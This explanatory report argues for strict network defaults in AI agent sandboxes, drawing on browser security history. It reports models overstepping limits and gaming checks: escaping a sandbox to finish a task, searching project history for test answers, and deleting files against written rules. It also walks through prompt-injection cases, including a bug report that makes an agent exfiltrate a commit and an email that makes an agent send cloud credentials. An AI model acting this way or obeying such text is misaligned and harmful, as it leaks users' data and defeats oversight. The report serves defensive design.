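# Default network and data permissions for AI agent sandboxes: what browser security history suggests

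## What an agent sandbox permits, and why browsers are a precedent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, such as a shell (the program that takes typed commands), a web browser or a file editor. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write programs and run them on the user's computer or on a machine in the cloud. A sandbox is a boundary that limits which files, processes and network addresses the running code can reach. The operating system or another program outside the model enforces it. Its default permissions are what it allows before a user or administrator changes any setting, and for most users they determine what the agent can read and where it can send data. Web browsers have faced a similar problem since 1995, when they began to run programs that came with the pages their users opened.

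### The agent and its code runtime

Codex first puts the user's request in a prompt, the text the model receives. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. Codex carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer who works on Codex.

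The model only produces text. The commands it writes run in a separate code runtime, which may be a laptop, a virtual machine or a container on a server. Code that an agent writes can therefore use whatever files, credentials and network access that environment provides, as OpenAI's developer page *Sandbox security* notes.

The loop also explains prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a page, file or tool result as an instruction although the user did not give it. This can happen because tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels some parts of the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, but these labels only influence the model and cannot stop a command. The same problem arises when an agent reads a web page. Once software has turned the page into text for the model, an outside advertisement and the site's own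 checkout button "are both just text", according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

### What a sandbox limits

Limits on file reads determine which private data the code can see. Limits on file writes determine what it can change or destroy. They also protect the sandbox itself, because code that can write anywhere can alter programs or settings files that the computer will use later, and so gain wider access on the next run. Anthropic gives this warning in the Claude Code documentation to users who are considering turning off the file limits.

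Process limits matter because one command usually starts others. A test run may launch a dozen programs, so limiting only the first would do little. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation page on the local version of Codex, version-control tools, package managers and test runners inherit the limits on the agent's command.

Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. A sandbox can block all egress or permit it only to destinations on an allowlist. Often the traffic must pass through a program outside the sandboxed code, called a proxy, which checks the destination. The main purpose of these restrictions is to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

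Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) are a special case because anyone who holds one can act as the user on systems outside the sandbox. A proxy can help protect them too. OpenAI recommends keeping keys for outside services out of the environment and having a broker add them to approved outgoing requests, so the agent's code can use a service without seeing the key. Copying a key from a secure vault into the environment does not hide it from the code, which can read the copy.

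File limits and network limits depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox for Claude Code, it explained that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files such as login keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

A product's sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. In Codex, it applies to the shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other services) must enforce their own limits. The sandbox in Claude Code also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so if a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the agent may still be able to read it with those tools.

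Approval prompts pause the agent until a person decides whether to allow an action, whereas the sandbox makes some actions impossible unless someone widens its permissions.

### A bug report with an instruction in it

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the page on network settings for the cloud version of Codex, gives an example that separates these permissions well. A developer asks Codex to fix an issue, a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub. Strangers can usually file issues on public projects. This one seems to describe an ordinary fault in a script, and it includes a request to run the script and supply the output. The script actually sends the latest commit, the most recent saved set of changes to the code, to an outside server. Codex runs it, and the attacker receives the data.

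OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit message. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, describes it as the whole commit. His is the better reading because the script's output would include the changed lines of code as well as the message. The difference matters a lot for a company with a private codebase.

Codex needs several permissions before the commit can leave the sandbox. It has to read the issue, which puts a stranger's text into the prompt. Blocking this would stop the attack, but it would also stop the work, because the issue describes the task. Codex also has to read the repository, which holds the project's code and history. This gives the script something to steal, but an agent cannot repair code that it cannot read. Finally, Codex needs permission to run programs so that it can test the repair.

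Fixing the bug does not, however, require a connection to the outside server. If the sandbox blocks egress, as Codex's cloud version does by default while the agent is working, the script runs but the data stays in the sandbox. If the sandbox has an allowlist, the outcome depends on whether the list includes the attacker's server or a service through which the attacker can collect data. If egress is open, the script sends the commit to the attacker. The network permission therefore determines whether the data leaks, and it is the permission an operator can withhold with the least disruption. Blocking all access still disrupts many projects, which download software packages while they build and test, so vendors offer allowlists as well as an off switch.

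The script in the example needs no password to read the commit because it has ambient authority, which is access attached automatically to every action, whoever caused it. Login cookies are the best-known case. Browsers have traditionally attached a site's cookie to every request for that site, whichever page sent it. W3C's *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, an editors' draft from the web's main standards body, explains that an unrelated site can therefore forge requests that the server can hardly tell from the user's own. Barth's 2011 internet standard for cookies had already warned that they encourage developers to rely on ambient authority.

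In an agent's shell, likewise, a command that originated in a stranger's bug report runs with the same access as one the developer wanted. Agents that operate a browser also inherit its cookies. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for such agents, describes them as acting with the authority of logged-in sessions while they handle untrusted content.

Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights manipulates it into using its rights on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts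 and approve payments. The agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has, was large from the day the company set it up.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks of AI agents by cause into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse can be malicious or careless. A user may want to harm someone, or may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand.

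Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports about agents and files. In one, Codex deleted personal photos over two days, despite a written rule that restricted deletion to the project's own directories. In another, it rolled back six hours of unsaved programming work with a type of command that the project's instructions prohibited. These are users' own accounts, but they illustrate the weakness of a rule that exists only as text in the prompt.

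External attackers use prompt injection, and also conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Any of these causes could leak the commit in OpenAI's example. A disloyal employee could ask the agent to send it, the model could post it to a public site while looking for help with an error, or the bug report could contain an instruction to send it. In each case, a program tries to connect to an address, and the sandbox boundary permits or refuses the connection without anyone having to work out who or what prompted it.

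That is a large advantage, because the cause can be hard to establish. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in a controlled internal test, sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request to run a prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to catch departures from the user's intent, so they did not flag an instruction that came from the user, even though the attack came from outside. Claude had read access to the credentials file and open egress, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on those two permissions would have worked. Its engineers also make the general point that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whichever of the three causes is at work.

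The same boundary can protect third parties from a malicious user. In the system card for codex-1, an early Codex model, OpenAI listed the lack of internet access as a safeguard against people using the agent to attack other computers.

Training and filters make failures rarer. Anthropic reported in its May post that, on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. Newer models may well do better, but an attacker can keep trying, and the rate doesn't measure how bad a success would be. Anthropic's engineers therefore assess risk by both the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius, or how much damage it could do. They say the blast radius only grows as agents gain capabilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take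 down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

The six government agencies advise much more caution. They recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and use them only for low-risk tasks. Both the agencies and Anthropic want to limit the damage an agent can do. The agencies would do this largely by giving agents less to do, while Anthropic would put a firmer boundary around agents that do more.

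### Why defaults matter more than available settings

A sandbox protects only the people who have it switched on. Anthropic's May post describes a Claude Code sandbox that allows writes only inside the workspace and denies network access by default. But according to the documentation, as of October 2026, "the sandbox is off by default", so someone who installs Claude Code and starts work has none of these protections. The documentation also explains that if the sandbox cannot start, because a component is missing or the platform does not support it, commands run without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

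Large organisations can write their own rules. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for its internal use of Codex, it allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An individual developer is unlikely to write such rules, or to read the sandbox documentation before the first session.

An old argument from computer security also favors strict defaults, because people are more likely to notice when they are wrong. If a default is too strict, a task fails, the user complains and someone adds an exception, whereas everything still works if it is too loose. In the bug report example, a developer with open egress might see a finished repair and no sign that the commit had been sent anywhere. Asking the user at each step is a poor substitute for a sound default, since Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention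 to each as the number grew.

Strict defaults can fail too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes reports of users who turned off every protection in Codex because the sandbox blocked the graphics processor they needed or crashed on their version of Linux. Another user found the default too restrictive and full access too permissive, and asked for a mode in between. These individual complaints don't establish how common the problem is, but they suggest that people will turn off a sandbox's protections if the default blocks ordinary work.

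### The parallel with browsers

A browser runs code from whatever site the user opens, on a machine where the same user may be logged in to a bank, an employer and an email account. An agent reads text and runs code from bug reports, web pages and software packages by people the user has never met, alongside private source code, documents and keys. In both cases, the vendor sets default permissions that determine what the strangers' material may read and where it may send it. Browser makers have been making such decisions for three decades and have had to tighten some of them. One was to send cookies automatically. The W3C draft's editors judged that this made the web "unsafe by default", and it left each site to build its own defences against requests that its users had never meant to send.

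## The same-origin policy: reading is blocked, sending is not

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one website from reading another's content. Ruderman, in *The Same Origin Policy*, a page from Mozilla's archives, dates it to Netscape Navigator 2.0, whose first test version came out in September 1995. Navigator 2.0 was also the first browser to run JavaScript, which let a page's author write small programs that ran on the visitor's computer. These scripts could examine and change the page they came with. The browser could also open pages from several sites at once, in separate windows or in frames within one page, so without some rule a script from one site could have read pages from the others.

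Browser makers later extended the rule to new features one at a time. In Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, Zalewski (2008) described the same-origin policy as a set of mechanisms with "some superficial resemblance" and important differences, rather than a single policy.

### What counts as an origin

*The Web Origin Concept* (RFC 6454; Barth, 2011), an internet standards document, set out a common definition of an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port. The scheme is the protocol at the start of an address, such as http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the full name of the server, and the port is a number that separates services on one machine. To work out an origin, the browser converts the scheme and host to lower case and, if the address gives no port, uses the scheme's default. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts are identical.

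| First address | Second address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com/path/file` | Yes | Only the path differs, and the path does not count |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:80/` | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:8080/` | No | Different port |
| `http://example.com/` | `https://example.com/` | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
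| `http://example.com/` | `http://www.example.com/` | No | Different host |
| `https://example.edu/~ana/` | `https://example.edu/~ben/` | Yes | Two students' pages with the same scheme, host and port |

The scheme matters because someone who controls the network can alter an unencrypted page. If the http and https versions of a site shared an origin, the altered page could read the encrypted one. The last row shows a weakness of the definition, since the browser puts no barrier between the two students' pages even though the students may not trust each other. Barth calls this level of detail partly "a historical artifact", and warns that giving a privilege to only some pages in an origin doesn't work, because the other pages can usually get it through the pages that have it.

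Files on the user's disk have no host, and the standard leaves each browser to decide how to treat them. In Zalewski's survey, five of eight desktop browser versions let a web page saved on the disk read unrelated files there. Barth considers it most secure to give every file its own origin. Browser makers are still tightening these defaults. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) for version 153, released in July, browser extensions can no longer read local files unless the user grants a separate permission.

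A script has the origin of the page it runs in, wherever the script came from. If a shop's page loads a script from an advertising company, the script can read everything that the shop's own code can read. So can a script that an attacker inserts into the page, which is called cross-site scripting. In Barth's example, a script inserted into a page with access to medical records might be able to read the records too.

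### What the policy stops and what it leaves open

Suppose a user is logged in to a bank and opens an unrelated page that contains a hostile script. Under the original handling of cookies, the following happens:

1. The script tells the browser to fetch the user's list of transactions from the bank.
2. The browser sends the request and attaches the bank's login cookie. The bank recognises its customer and returns the list.
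3. The browser compares the origin of the page with the origin of the reply. They differ, so it withholds the reply from the script.

The script can't read the transactions, but the request has already reached the bank. The browser makes the same comparison when a script tries to read another window or frame. This check restricts scripts, but an AI agent built into the browser may have access to both pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that some of these browsers weaken the policy as a result.

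A page can still show images from other origins, apply their style sheets, run their scripts and display their pages in a frame. It can also send information to them through links, forms and requests from scripts. Barth describes some limits on the format of these messages, such as a ban on custom headers (extra labelled lines in a request), but none on the destination. Browsers allow requests to other origins because blocking them all would make it impossible to follow hyperlinks between origins.

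A script can therefore send whatever it can read on its own page to any server, for example by submitting a form. Some early browsers tried to prevent this. Barth writes that exfiltration prevention and taint tracking, which marks private data and follows it through a program, both proved difficult to implement at the time. Netscape included experimental taint checking in Navigator 3 but left it off by default. Much later, Content Security Policy let sites restrict where their own pages may connect.

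### Cookies and forged requests

The attacker in the bank example wanted to read the reply, but an attacker who wants to move money doesn't need it. If the hostile page makes the browser send a transfer request with the login cookie, the bank may carry it out. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues) attributes it to the browser's ambient authority.

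Large companies made this mistake. In *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, Zeller (2008) announced four such flaws, found with the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, at ING Direct, YouTube, MetaFilter and the New York Times (Willison, 2008). The flaw at ING Direct, a bank, let attackers transfer money out of customers' accounts. The one at the New York Times exposed readers' email addresses. The newspaper had known of the flaw for a year and fixed it within days of the announcement. The other three sites had fixed theirs beforehand.

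The usual fix was a token, a random value that the site places in each of its forms and checks when the form is submitted. A hostile page can still send a request, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the token in the bank's form, so the bank rejects the forgery. But every site has to add tokens to every action that changes something, and a single omission leaves that action open to forgery.

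Servers could also check where a request came from. Browsers already sent the previous page's address in a header called Referer, but that address can reveal private information, and many networks removed it. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, found shortcomings in all three of the main defences in use in 2008. According to the summary by Stanford Web Security Research, they tested Referer on 283,945 advertisement views and found it still reliable over encrypted connections. For the long term, they proposed a new header, Origin, which would identify the requesting site without revealing the page's full address.

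SameSite, a label that a site puts on a cookie, limits the ambient authority itself. With the value Strict, the browser attaches the cookie only to requests that start from the same site. With Lax, it also attaches the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link from another site, so that people stay logged in. In 2020 Chrome began to treat cookies without a label as Lax, which gave its users some protection even on sites that had not set one.

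A site is broader than an origin because it includes every host under one registered domain. An insecure forum on one subdomain can therefore still send requests with cookies to a shop on another. Cookies have had a wider scope than origins from the start, and Zalewski observes that this sometimes undid separations the same-origin policy would otherwise have provided. A SameSite cookie only removes the user's authority from a request. The browser still sends the request, along with any data the page has put in it.

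### The exceptions developers asked for

The block on reading also interfered with legitimate uses. A company might run its shop and its news pages on separate hosts and want them to share data. In 1996 Netscape introduced `document.domain`, a setting that let a page shorten its own host name for the same-origin check. In Ruderman's example, a page at `store.company.com` changes the value to `company.com` and is then treated as part of that shorter domain.

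But any page in the domain could do the same. If the shop and the news pages both switched to the shorter name, a badly written forum on a third subdomain could switch too, and then read and alter both. Zalewski calls the mechanism a "security tarpit" and concludes that many sites could not use it safely.

Developers with pages on unrelated domains used another method, called JSONP. Browsers let a page run scripts from any domain, so a server could wrap its data in a script that passed the data to a function on the requesting page. This required no change to browsers, but the page had to trust the other server completely, since any code the server returned would run with the page's full access. If the server relied on cookies to decide whose data to return, any other site the user visited could also load the script and receive that user's data.

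Adobe's Flash, a browser add-on for video and games, let a site publish a file listing the domains whose Flash programs could read from it. An asterisk in the file allowed every domain. This was harmless on a server with only public data, but on a site where people logged in, it removed the same-origin policy's protection from the whole site, because a Flash program on any page could make requests with the visitor's cookies and read the replies.

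The standard replacement is Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), in which the server that receives a request specifies who may read the reply. The browser adds an Origin header naming the requesting origin, and passes the reply to the script only if the reply contains a header that permits this origin. For requests that an ordinary form could not have made, such as one to delete a record, the browser first sends a "preflight" request to check whether the server permits the real one, and sends the real one only if it does. CORS has a wildcard too, but browsers do not accept it for requests that carry cookies.

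Browser vendors took years to agree on this. The draft that Zalewski described in 2008 let browsers send simple requests to fetch data without a preflight, because fetching a page was supposed to change nothing on the server. Many sites did not follow that convention, and Mozilla dropped the feature from Firefox 3. Microsoft offered a safer but less useful scheme that sent no cookies. Firefox 3.5 and Safari 4 later adopted CORS, followed by Internet Explorer 10.

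CORS protects the receiving server and its users from a hostile page. It does not stop a page from leaking data, because the attacker can collect the data on a server that accepts requests from every origin.

### The user's own machine and local network

For most of the web's history, a page on the public internet could also send requests to the user's router, printer or office server, and to programs running on the user's own computer. These devices often trust requests from the same network. MDN's documentation page *Local network access* describes a common attack in which a website changes a router's DNS settings, which determine where the user's computer looks up internet addresses. The attacker can then direct the user to fake sites. The attack is easier because many people never change their router's original password.

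A privacy scandal added to the pressure for change. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that tracking scripts from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had followed millions of Android users across the web by connecting to the users' own devices, according to *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the summary of a FOSDEM talk on Firefox's response.

Google had already tried Private Network Access, in which the browser sent a preflight and the local device had to agree to receive the request. This would have protected a router whose maker didn't know about the scheme, because the router would not have replied correctly. But a program cooperating with the website can agree. The replacement, Local Network Access, asks the user for permission. Google (2025) announced it in June and let people test it in Chrome 138. In *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome team's launch notice, Thompson (2025) planned to release it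 in version 141, but a bug affecting login pages for public Wi-Fi on Android delayed it by one version.

Chrome 142 introduced the permission prompt on October 28, 2025. According to Google's *Chrome 142* (2025), the prompt appears when a public website tries to reach a local address or the user's own machine, or when a site on the local network tries to reach the user's machine. Only pages with a secure connection can ask for permission. Google wanted to prevent forged requests to devices such as routers, and to make it harder for sites to identify users by what is on their network.

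The first version covered ordinary requests from scripts, embedded content and frames, but not WebSockets and WebTransport, which keep a connection open, or WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls. Google's *Chrome 147* (2026) extended the prompt to WebSockets and WebTransport on April 7, 2026, more than five months after the launch, and closed a gap for service workers, which are scripts that run in the background. Chrome 154 added the check to Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads that sites could have used to bypass it. MDN lists WebRTC among the connections covered, but the notes for Chrome 142 and 147 do not. Chrome 147 also left out main-frame navigation, in which the whole page moves to a local address.

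Firefox followed in 2026. Its April release notes for version 150 announced the restrictions for all users, but Mozilla later removed the announcement, LWN (2026) reported. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) described a gradual introduction on desktop computers, and Mozilla turned the restrictions on by default for all users with version 153 on July 21. According to CyberInsider, users can allow or block a site's access temporarily or have Firefox remember their decision. Safari was further behind. On the day Firefox 153 came out, Gower (2026) wrote that no native prompt existed yet, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, a work item for Safari's browser engine.

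The prompt also has weaknesses. In the master's thesis *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) found the standard effective against traditional DNS rebinding, in which a hostile site makes its own name point to a local address so that the origin check still passes. The protection was weaker against some coordinated adversaries. According to Thompson, companies can also switch the restriction off for every site with a single wildcard.

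### The lesson for defaults

Netscape had good reason to leave sending open in 1995. Links, forms and images from other servers were already part of the web, and a browser that blocked them would have been useless. But once millions of sites depended on sending requests to other servers, browser makers could restrict it only piece by piece, with exceptions and trial periods even for small changes. Thompson estimated that one side effect of the local network prompt, a conflict with the rules on unencrypted content, would affect at most 0.004% of page loads, yet Chrome still gave sites a temporary way to opt out.

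An agent sandbox can restrict network access more tightly than a browser can, because most coding tasks need far fewer destinations than a person browsing the web. A sandbox that limits only what the agent's code can read repeats the 1995 choice to leave sending open. Blocking outbound traffic by default and allowing destinations as tasks require them avoids much of the repair that browsers later needed. Chrome's gaps also suggest putting the check at one point that all traffic must pass through, since separate checks for each kind of connection will miss some kinds.

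## Content Security Policy and Connection Allowlists: lists of permitted addresses

Browsers later added lists of permitted addresses, but the first had a different purpose. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that a site sends to tell the browser what its page may load and run, and from where. Researchers proposed it in 2010 as a second defence against cross-site scripting. The first defence is to clean any text that visitors supply before putting it into a page. If developers fail to clean some of it, an attacker can still insert a script, but with CSP the browser should refuse to run it because its source is not on the site's list.

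An allowlist in an agent sandbox works on the same principle, and websites have been writing such lists since 2012.

### A policy read line by line

Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?*, a 2020 study of how sites have used CSP, explain it with a six-line example:

| Line in the policy | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| `script-src 'self'` | Runs scripts only from the page's own origin |
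| `img-src https://b.com` | Loads images only from `b.com`, over an encrypted connection |
| `default-src https:` | Accepts any server with an encrypted connection for all other types of content, such as fonts |
| `frame-ancestors https://*.a.com` | Lets only subdomains of `a.com` display the page in a frame |
| `report-uri https://a.com/csp.php` | Sends reports of violations to this address |
| `upgrade-insecure-requests` | Changes unencrypted addresses in the page to encrypted ones |

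The first line also makes the browser refuse inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because attackers often inject code this way. A site can lift this restriction with the keyword `unsafe-inline`. It can also send the policy in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations but does not block them.

The example policy does little to stop data from leaving the page. CSP has a separate rule, `connect-src`, for connections that scripts open. The example doesn't include that rule, so its third line applies instead, and any script that does run on the page can send data to any server over an encrypted connection.

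### Google's 2016 study

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two colleagues at Google tested how well sites' policies stopped injected scripts. They used a Google search index of about 100 billion pages from over 1 billion hostnames, all crawled in the previous 20 days or so, and found CSP on 1,680,867 hosts. About a million of these hosts belonged to five e-commerce applications that used only a few policies between them, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

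They then checked each policy automatically for four faults:

- It allowed inline scripts without further conditions.
- It had no rule for plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts too.
- It contained a wildcard that admitted any server.
- It listed a host with a function that an attacker could use to run a script.

An attacker who could insert text into a page could get around 94.72% of the distinct policies. Much of this was due to misconfiguration, since 84.38% of policies allowed inline scripts. Separately, 75.81% of policies listed at least one unsafe host. Many policies had both faults and would have failed even with a perfect list.

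The 2,437 policies that avoided inline scripts and general wildcards provide better evidence about the lists themselves. The researchers could still bypass 51.05% of these policies, and 41.65% listed an unsafe host. Both figures are minimums, because the automated search covered only a few kinds of unsafe function.

The cause was that a host serves many things and a site usually needs only one of them. A developer may list a host to load a mapping script, but the same host may also offer JSONP, an older method of wrapping data in a script, and let whoever makes the request choose which function the script calls. An attacker who can insert text into the page can then request a script from that host and influence what it does, and the browser allows the request because the host is on the list. The host's owner may never have heard of CSP and has little reason to remove JSONP, which is harmless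 until another site lists the host in its policy.

Longer lists were more likely to include such a host. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length, while very short lists were fairly safe. Of the 15 entries that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 had an unsafe function, although two of these were exploitable only if the policy also let scripts run text as code. Fixing the most popular hosts would not have helped much. Ten of them were enough to bypass 68% of all policies, but even with those ten fixed, 66% could still have been bypassed through the remaining hosts.

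CSP's second version let sites permit a particular folder on a host, but this did not solve the problem either. Browsers stop checking the folder after a redirect, which is a server's instruction to fetch a different address. An attacker can therefore reach other folders on that host if any permitted host will redirect to an address the attacker chooses.

Google had the same trouble with its own lists. In February 2015 it introduced a policy for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Google had to make five major revisions to the policy that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included a JSONP function that undermined the policy.

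### Nonces and strict-dynamic

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that sites mark the individual scripts they want to run instead of listing hosts for scripts. The server marks them with a nonce, a new random value it generates each time it sends the page. It puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching value. An attacker who inserts a script cannot predict the nonce, so the browser blocks the script even if it comes from a well-known host.

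Many scripts load other scripts, however, and a library written by another company does not have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed `strict-dynamic`, a keyword that makes the browser trust any script that a marked script loads through the usual programming interface. The browser then ignores the list of hosts. When Google Maps Activities switched to `strict-dynamic`, its developers no longer had to change the policy.

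The researchers acknowledged that if a marked script takes the address of another script from text that an attacker controls, the browser will load the attacker's code from any host, whereas a list of hosts would have limited the attacker to the hosts on it. A site that wants both protections can send two policies, and the browser will enforce both.

Nonces work because the developer knows which scripts belong on the page. They help less with code that an AI agent has just written, since the operator may want to run the code without trusting it. Nonces also don't restrict where a running script sends data.

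### What sites went through to deploy a policy

Roth and colleagues followed 10,000 highly ranked domains from 2012 to 2018, using the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages and their headers. By December 2018, 1,032 of these sites enforced a CSP, but only 421 used it to restrict scripts. The others mostly used it for simpler jobs, such as upgrading connections to encrypted ones. Among the 421, almost 90% still allowed inline scripts without nonces or hashes (fingerprints of the exact text of a script). Only 24 sites used nonces at any time in 2018, and 8 used `strict-dynamic`. The Archive data covered only the sites' start pages, so it may have missed some use on other pages.

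Report-only mode was supposed to make deployment easier. Of the 449 sites that tried a content policy in this mode, more than half never enforced any CSP, and only 130 later enforced one that restricted content.

Airbnb kept revising its policy for more than three years. It started in November 2014 with a report-only policy that listed 17 sites, but within five months the policy accepted scripts from any server with an encrypted connection. Between May 2015 and December 2017, Airbnb changed its enforced policy 222 times, but only to update the hashes of its inline scripts, so the policy still accepted scripts from any such server. It introduced a limited list in January 2018, withdrew it three days later and brought it back in March. The list eventually contained 33 sites. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, made 29 attempts at an enforced policy before it abandoned CSP in November 2018.

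GitHub did much better. It began in 2013 with five sites on its list, then moved all its scripts to one host of its own and listed only that. This fits Google's finding that very short lists were fairly safe. Few sites could copy GitHub, though, because most depended on scripts from advertising, analytics and other companies. Roth and colleagues found that other companies' code was responsible for the violation in more than half of the abandoned policies where they could identify one.

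A list can also become unsafe without anyone editing it. Of the 373 sites that listed at least one domain for scripts, 50 (13%) listed a domain that an attacker could potentially have exploited. Some domains had expired or had never had an owner, so anyone could have registered them. Others appeared to be typing errors, including one that stayed in the credit agency Experian's policy for seven months. Others pointed to private network addresses, where another device on the user's local network could have answered. Dropbox, which otherwise used CSP very well, listed one of these for three months.

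An agent sandbox that identifies destinations by name depends on domain registrations in the same way, so someone has to check old entries as well as approve new ones.

### Why CSP did not keep data in

Weichselbaum and colleagues saw little value in CSP's other rules unless the policy first stopped hostile scripts, which could get around the rest. The standards community took a long time to decide whether CSP was meant to prevent leaks at all. In September 2024, the agenda of W3C's *Web Application Security Working Group* (2024) still included the question of whether CSP's threat model should cover exfiltration.

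CSP's structure also makes it difficult to prevent data leaks. It has separate rules for scripts, images, fonts, frames, form submissions and other kinds of request, but any of them can carry data out, for example in the address of an image. West, a Google engineer who co-edits the CSP standard, argues in the draft specification *Connection Allowlists* that a leak through a font request is as bad as one through a script request. A developer who wants to keep data in gains nothing from distinguishing between request types, and one loose rule is enough to let the data out.

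West gives two examples of connections that fall outside these rules. In DNS prefetching, the browser looks up a host's network address before it needs to connect, so outside servers receive the host's name even if the browser never requests a page. WebRTC connects browsers directly to each other and can carry data other than video calls.

### Connection Allowlists

West's alternative is a single list for all of a page's connections, whatever their purpose. West (2025) submitted the proposal on November 25, 2025, to the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features. Toreini (2026) sent the group's comments in February, calling the proposal "generally sensible" but asking for evidence that average developers wanted it. West (2026) answered that developers had been asking for protection against leaks for some time, and that current interest came mainly from people who wanted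 to sandbox "agent-generated, untrusted content". Microsoft and Google were interested in that use.

Chrome's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), which announces a public test in Chrome 148 to 151, also lists generated code first among the uses. If a site lets people run code written by an AI model, the allowlist can stop that code from sending data to outside domains. Chrome's examples are Sheets Canvas and development sandboxes.

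A site might send this header with a page:

`Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://api.example.com/v1/*")`

The browser then applies the draft's rule as follows:

1. It replaces `response-origin` with the origin that served the page, which gives it a list of two address patterns.
2. Before it opens a connection for the page, it compares the address with each pattern. One match is enough.
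3. If nothing matches, it blocks the connection before any data leaves, and reports the attempt if the site has named an address for reports.

In this example, the page can contact only its own server and addresses under `/v1/` at `api.example.com`. For a DNS lookup, the browser has only a host name to compare, so it allows the lookup if any pattern could permit a connection to that host. If the site also has a CSP, a connection must satisfy both the CSP and the allowlist.

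Under the draft, the browser skips a pattern in the header that it cannot read, which makes the policy stricter. But if the site forgets the parentheses around the list, the browser finds no policy and lets the page connect anywhere.

### Redirects and video connections

A page that may contact one server could reach others if that server redirected its requests. The draft blocks every redirect to prevent this, though West doubted that the rule would be practical for real sites. *Connection Allowlists*, an explainer from WICG, the community group that hosts the proposal, notes that sign-in and payment services can send users through addresses that are hard to predict. It considers checking each redirect against the list, as CSP does, but this can reveal to a page how another site handled the request. The other options would let developers permit redirects for individual entries, either to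 any address or only to addresses on the list.

Chrome adopted a simpler solution, with one redirect setting for the whole list. Chromium (2025), the open-source code on which Chrome is based, blocks redirects unless the site allows them. *Connection Allowlist*, documentation from the violation-reporting service Report URI, warns that allowing redirects lets a page reach an unlisted origin through any permitted one.

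WebRTC has a similar setting, which also defaults to "block". Helme explains in *Connection Allowlist* that a call finds its endpoints during setup, so a list of address patterns cannot usefully describe them. Both defaults are good because a developer who overlooks either setting gets the stricter behaviour.

Covering every other kind of connection took longer. When Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) announced the trial in March, the list already applied to page content, navigation, redirects and DNS prefetching, but not yet to WebRTC, WebTransport or WebSockets. In July, according to a test record at Mozilla, Chromium's developers were still adding checks for the background scripts of payment apps. Local Network Access had similar gaps. In the draft, West favours a central check in the browser's networking code over separate checks in each feature, but acknowledges that separate checks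 might be simpler.

### Limits that the draft acknowledges

A Connection Allowlist applies to one page or background script, and other pages from the same origin may have a looser list or none. The same-origin policy does not separate these pages, so a hostile script on the restricted page may be able to use an unrestricted one to send data. Barth's warning about giving a privilege to only some pages in an origin applies to restrictions too. The draft's remedy is to run the restricted page in a browser sandbox that gives it its own origin. This suits generated code, which should not share an origin with the user's account pages anyway.

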